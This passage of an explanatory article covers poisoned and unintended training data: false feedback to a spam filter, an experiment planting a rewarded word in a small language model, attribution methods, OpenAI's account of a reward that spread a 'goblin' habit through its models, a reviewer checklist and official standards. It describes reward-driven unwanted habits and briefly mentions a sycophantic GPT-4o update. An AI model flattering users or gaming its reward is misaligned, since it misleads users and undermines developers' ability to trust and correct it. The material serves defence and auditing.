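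Suppose "invoice" starts with a weight of 0 and η = 1. A message containing only that word has *p* = 0.5, so a false "spam" report raises the weight by 0.5. The filter now gives the same message *p* = 0.62, so an honest "not spam" report lowers the weight by 0.62, to −0.12. Subtracting the 0.5 added by the false report leaves −0.62, but the weight would have been −0.5 with only the honest report.

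The reliable remedy is still to roll back and retrain. This is affordable for a spam filter, and the lineage records show which version came before the first false record. Retraining a large language model can cost far too much, so developers often filter its outputs or train it further, without knowing exactly how much of the false records' influence remains.

Removing one source of a behaviour may also leave another in place. Nautiyal (2026), in *Which Rollout Taught It That?*, trained a small language model to produce one invented word in response to another. The model first saw ten examples of the pairing, then received a bonus during reinforcement learning for some of the answers that contained the word. Removing the rewarded answers and retraining made the model produce the word less often, by 35, 15 and 30 percentage points in three runs, while removing the same number of random answers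 had no effect. But in the first run, the model still produced the word about 65% of the time, because the ten original examples remained.

### Working backwards from a behaviour

Sometimes engineers notice strange behaviour without knowing which records to suspect. They can try to find them with training-data attribution, which estimates how much each example contributed to a particular output. Many methods calculate how an example would change the model's weights, then compare this with the change that would make the output more likely.

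Nautiyal tested several of these methods in a similar experiment where the cause was known. About 40% of the answers the methods picked had received the bonus, against about 9% by chance. But ranking the training steps only by the size of the change, without considering the behaviour, did about as well. The methods had mostly identified the steps where the model learned a lot. Within those steps, they did no better than random picking, partly because they treated all the answers in a step as one.

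Scoring answers individually gave unstable results. On a scale where 0.5 is chance, one method scored 0.49, 0.62 and 0.63 in the three runs. When Nautiyal had the second model write a new set of answers, the score fell from 0.62 to 0.53. The experiment used one small model and one planted behaviour, but that should have made the cause easier to find than in a commercial system.

Attribution seems more promising outside reinforcement learning. *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization* (2026) adjusts one copy of a model towards an output and another away from it, then finds the training examples on which the two copies differ most. Its results agreed strongly with those from models retrained from scratch. However, *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) warns that a single method may give an incomplete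 view, and that people could choose whichever method supports their claim. A client in a dispute with a labelling supplier should therefore choose the methods before seeing the results.

Attribution is best used to list the training examples that may have caused a fault. Lineage records can show where each example came from, and retraining without it can test whether it contributed. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) distinguishes provenance, which can show which datasets were eligible for training, from cryptographic proof, which can show which batches the developer actually used.

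### How OpenAI traced the goblins

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a full investigation of this kind. After the launch of GPT-5.1 in November 2025, users complained that the model was overfamiliar, so the company checked the model's verbal habits. A safety researcher who had seen the words "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times asked for them to be included. ChatGPT's use of "goblin" had risen by 175% since the launch, and its use of "gremlin" by 52%. Neither increase seemed alarming, and OpenAI found the cause only after the habit became more obvious in GPT-5.4.

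The engineers narrowed it down in four steps:

1. They compared groups of users. "Nerdy", an optional personality for ChatGPT, produced 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of the mentions of goblins. The average Nerdy response therefore had about 78 times as many as other responses.
2. They compared answers to the same training tasks with and without the creature words. The reward signal for the Nerdy personality scored answers with the words higher in 76.2% of the datasets they checked.
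3. They followed the words through training. Mentions rose by almost the same proportion with and without the Nerdy prompt, although only answers with the prompt received the reward.
4. They searched the examples for fine-tuning GPT-5.5 and found many goblins and gremlins, along with raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons.

OpenAI had been reusing answers its models wrote during training as examples for further training. The reward made mentions of the creatures more common in those answers, and training on them then reinforced the habit.

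OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered creature words out of its training data. But GPT-5.5 had begun training before anyone found the cause, and it mentioned goblins more often than GPT-5.4 even though it never had the Nerdy personality. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious* quotes an instruction that OpenAI added to Codex, its coding tool, telling the model not to mention such creatures unless they are clearly relevant. The instruction changes individual answers but leaves the trained habit in place.

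A data-flow diagram should have shown an arrow from the store of model-written answers to the fine-tuning data, because text written for one personality's reward went from that store into training that affected everyone. If engineers had recorded the prompt and reward behind each answer, they could have found all the Nerdy examples in GPT-5.5's data without knowing which words to look for. Removing those examples by origin might also have caught habits that nobody had noticed yet, though it would have discarded many good ones. A word filter catches only habits that engineers already know about, and it can also remove good text, since OpenAI found that most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

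A data-flow diagram could not have shown that the reward gave higher scores to answers mentioning goblins. An arrow marked "reward for playful style" looks the same whichever answers score highly, so someone has to examine those answers. The diagram also could not have shown the habit spreading inside the model from Nerdy answers to others, because both depend on the same weights and no data flows between them. OpenAI saw the habit spreading during training, so at least some of the spread probably happened without the reused answers.

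The explanation is convincing because several independent comparisons point to the same reward. But it is less certain than Nautiyal's result, since OpenAI doesn't describe retraining a model without the reward to see whether the goblins disappeared. The company also accepts that the habit may have started before GPT-5.1. The fault arose without an attacker, as did the sycophantic update to GPT-4o.

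### A checklist for the reviewer

A reviewer who has to accept or reject a diagram can ask the team to demonstrate these points:

1. Every account that can write to a training store, and every job that has written to one, appears on the diagram or has a recorded exception.
2. A marked record has gone down each route and arrived with the expected label, weight and delay. None has arrived by a route that should be closed.
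3. Each flow into training has a note of who controls the content, label, selection, weight and timing.
4. The diagram includes every path from a model's output back into training, with the reward or rule that selects the output.
5. The team can list one account's or supplier's records, and the models trained on them, while the reviewer watches.
6. At least one test that can stop a launch uses labels that contributors to the training data can't influence.
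7. A named person redraws the diagram after any of the changes listed above, and can restore an older model and retrain it on clean data.

The fifth point is probably the most revealing, because claiming that lineage exists is much easier than producing it on request.

### What official texts ask for

*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), also known as NIST AI 100-2, is the standard American reference on attacks of this kind. The National Institute of Standards and Technology published it in March 2025, and in June noted an error that it plans to correct in a later version. The report provides a classification and a common vocabulary for other standards to use. These help in naming threats on a diagram, but a reviewer needs other documents to decide whether the diagram is good enough.

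The NSA guidance is more practical. The US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI released it with partners in Australia, New Zealand and the UK on 22 May 2025 (CISA, *New Best Practices Guide for Securing AI Data Released*, 2025). It is not legally binding, but it calls on organisations to log the path data takes through an AI system and to verify the system again whenever new data or user feedback enters the model. A filter that retrains every night would therefore need checking every night.

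ETSI, a European standards organisation, comes closest to the checklist in its standard EN 304 223. It adopted the standard on 8 December 2025, and national standards bodies had until 30 September 2026 to endorse it and withdraw any that conflicted. ETSI (2026) describes it as a baseline of 13 principles for AI systems in real use, including generative AI. Several of its provisions cover the same ground as the checklist:

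- Developers and operators must keep an inventory of their assets and how these connect, and developers must keep an audit trail for models and datasets.
- They must repeat their threat modelling when someone adds or changes a setting, and their data checks when they revise a model in response to user feedback or continuous learning.
- For public data, developers should record at least the source, such as a page's web address, and when they obtained it. The standard gives the reason that people tend to discover poisoning after training, if at all.

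An inventory of connected assets could be a data-flow diagram. But the standard doesn't require anyone to test it with marked records, and a team could meet the minimum requirements for public data without being able to find one user's votes.

*Article 15* of the EU AI Act is binding law, but it applies only to systems the Act classes as high-risk. If such a system keeps learning after release, its developers must eliminate or reduce, as far as possible, the risk that biased outputs influence its future input. The spam folder creates this kind of feedback loop. The article also requires measures, where appropriate, to prevent, detect and respond to data poisoning.

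These duties don't apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but in July the European Union postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as employment and credit assessment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by their own safety laws. The amendment took effect on 27 July, according to the National Law Review. It also allows the Commission to limit requirements, including Article 15, for some of those products if the laws covering them protect people at least as well.

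The mail provider's spam filter is very unlikely to count as high-risk. For systems that do, Article 15 requires resilience against "unauthorised third parties" who exploit a system's vulnerabilities, which may not cover a customer's false but honest-looking report. The separate requirement on data poisoning doesn't repeat that phrase, so a careful developer should assume it covers customers too.
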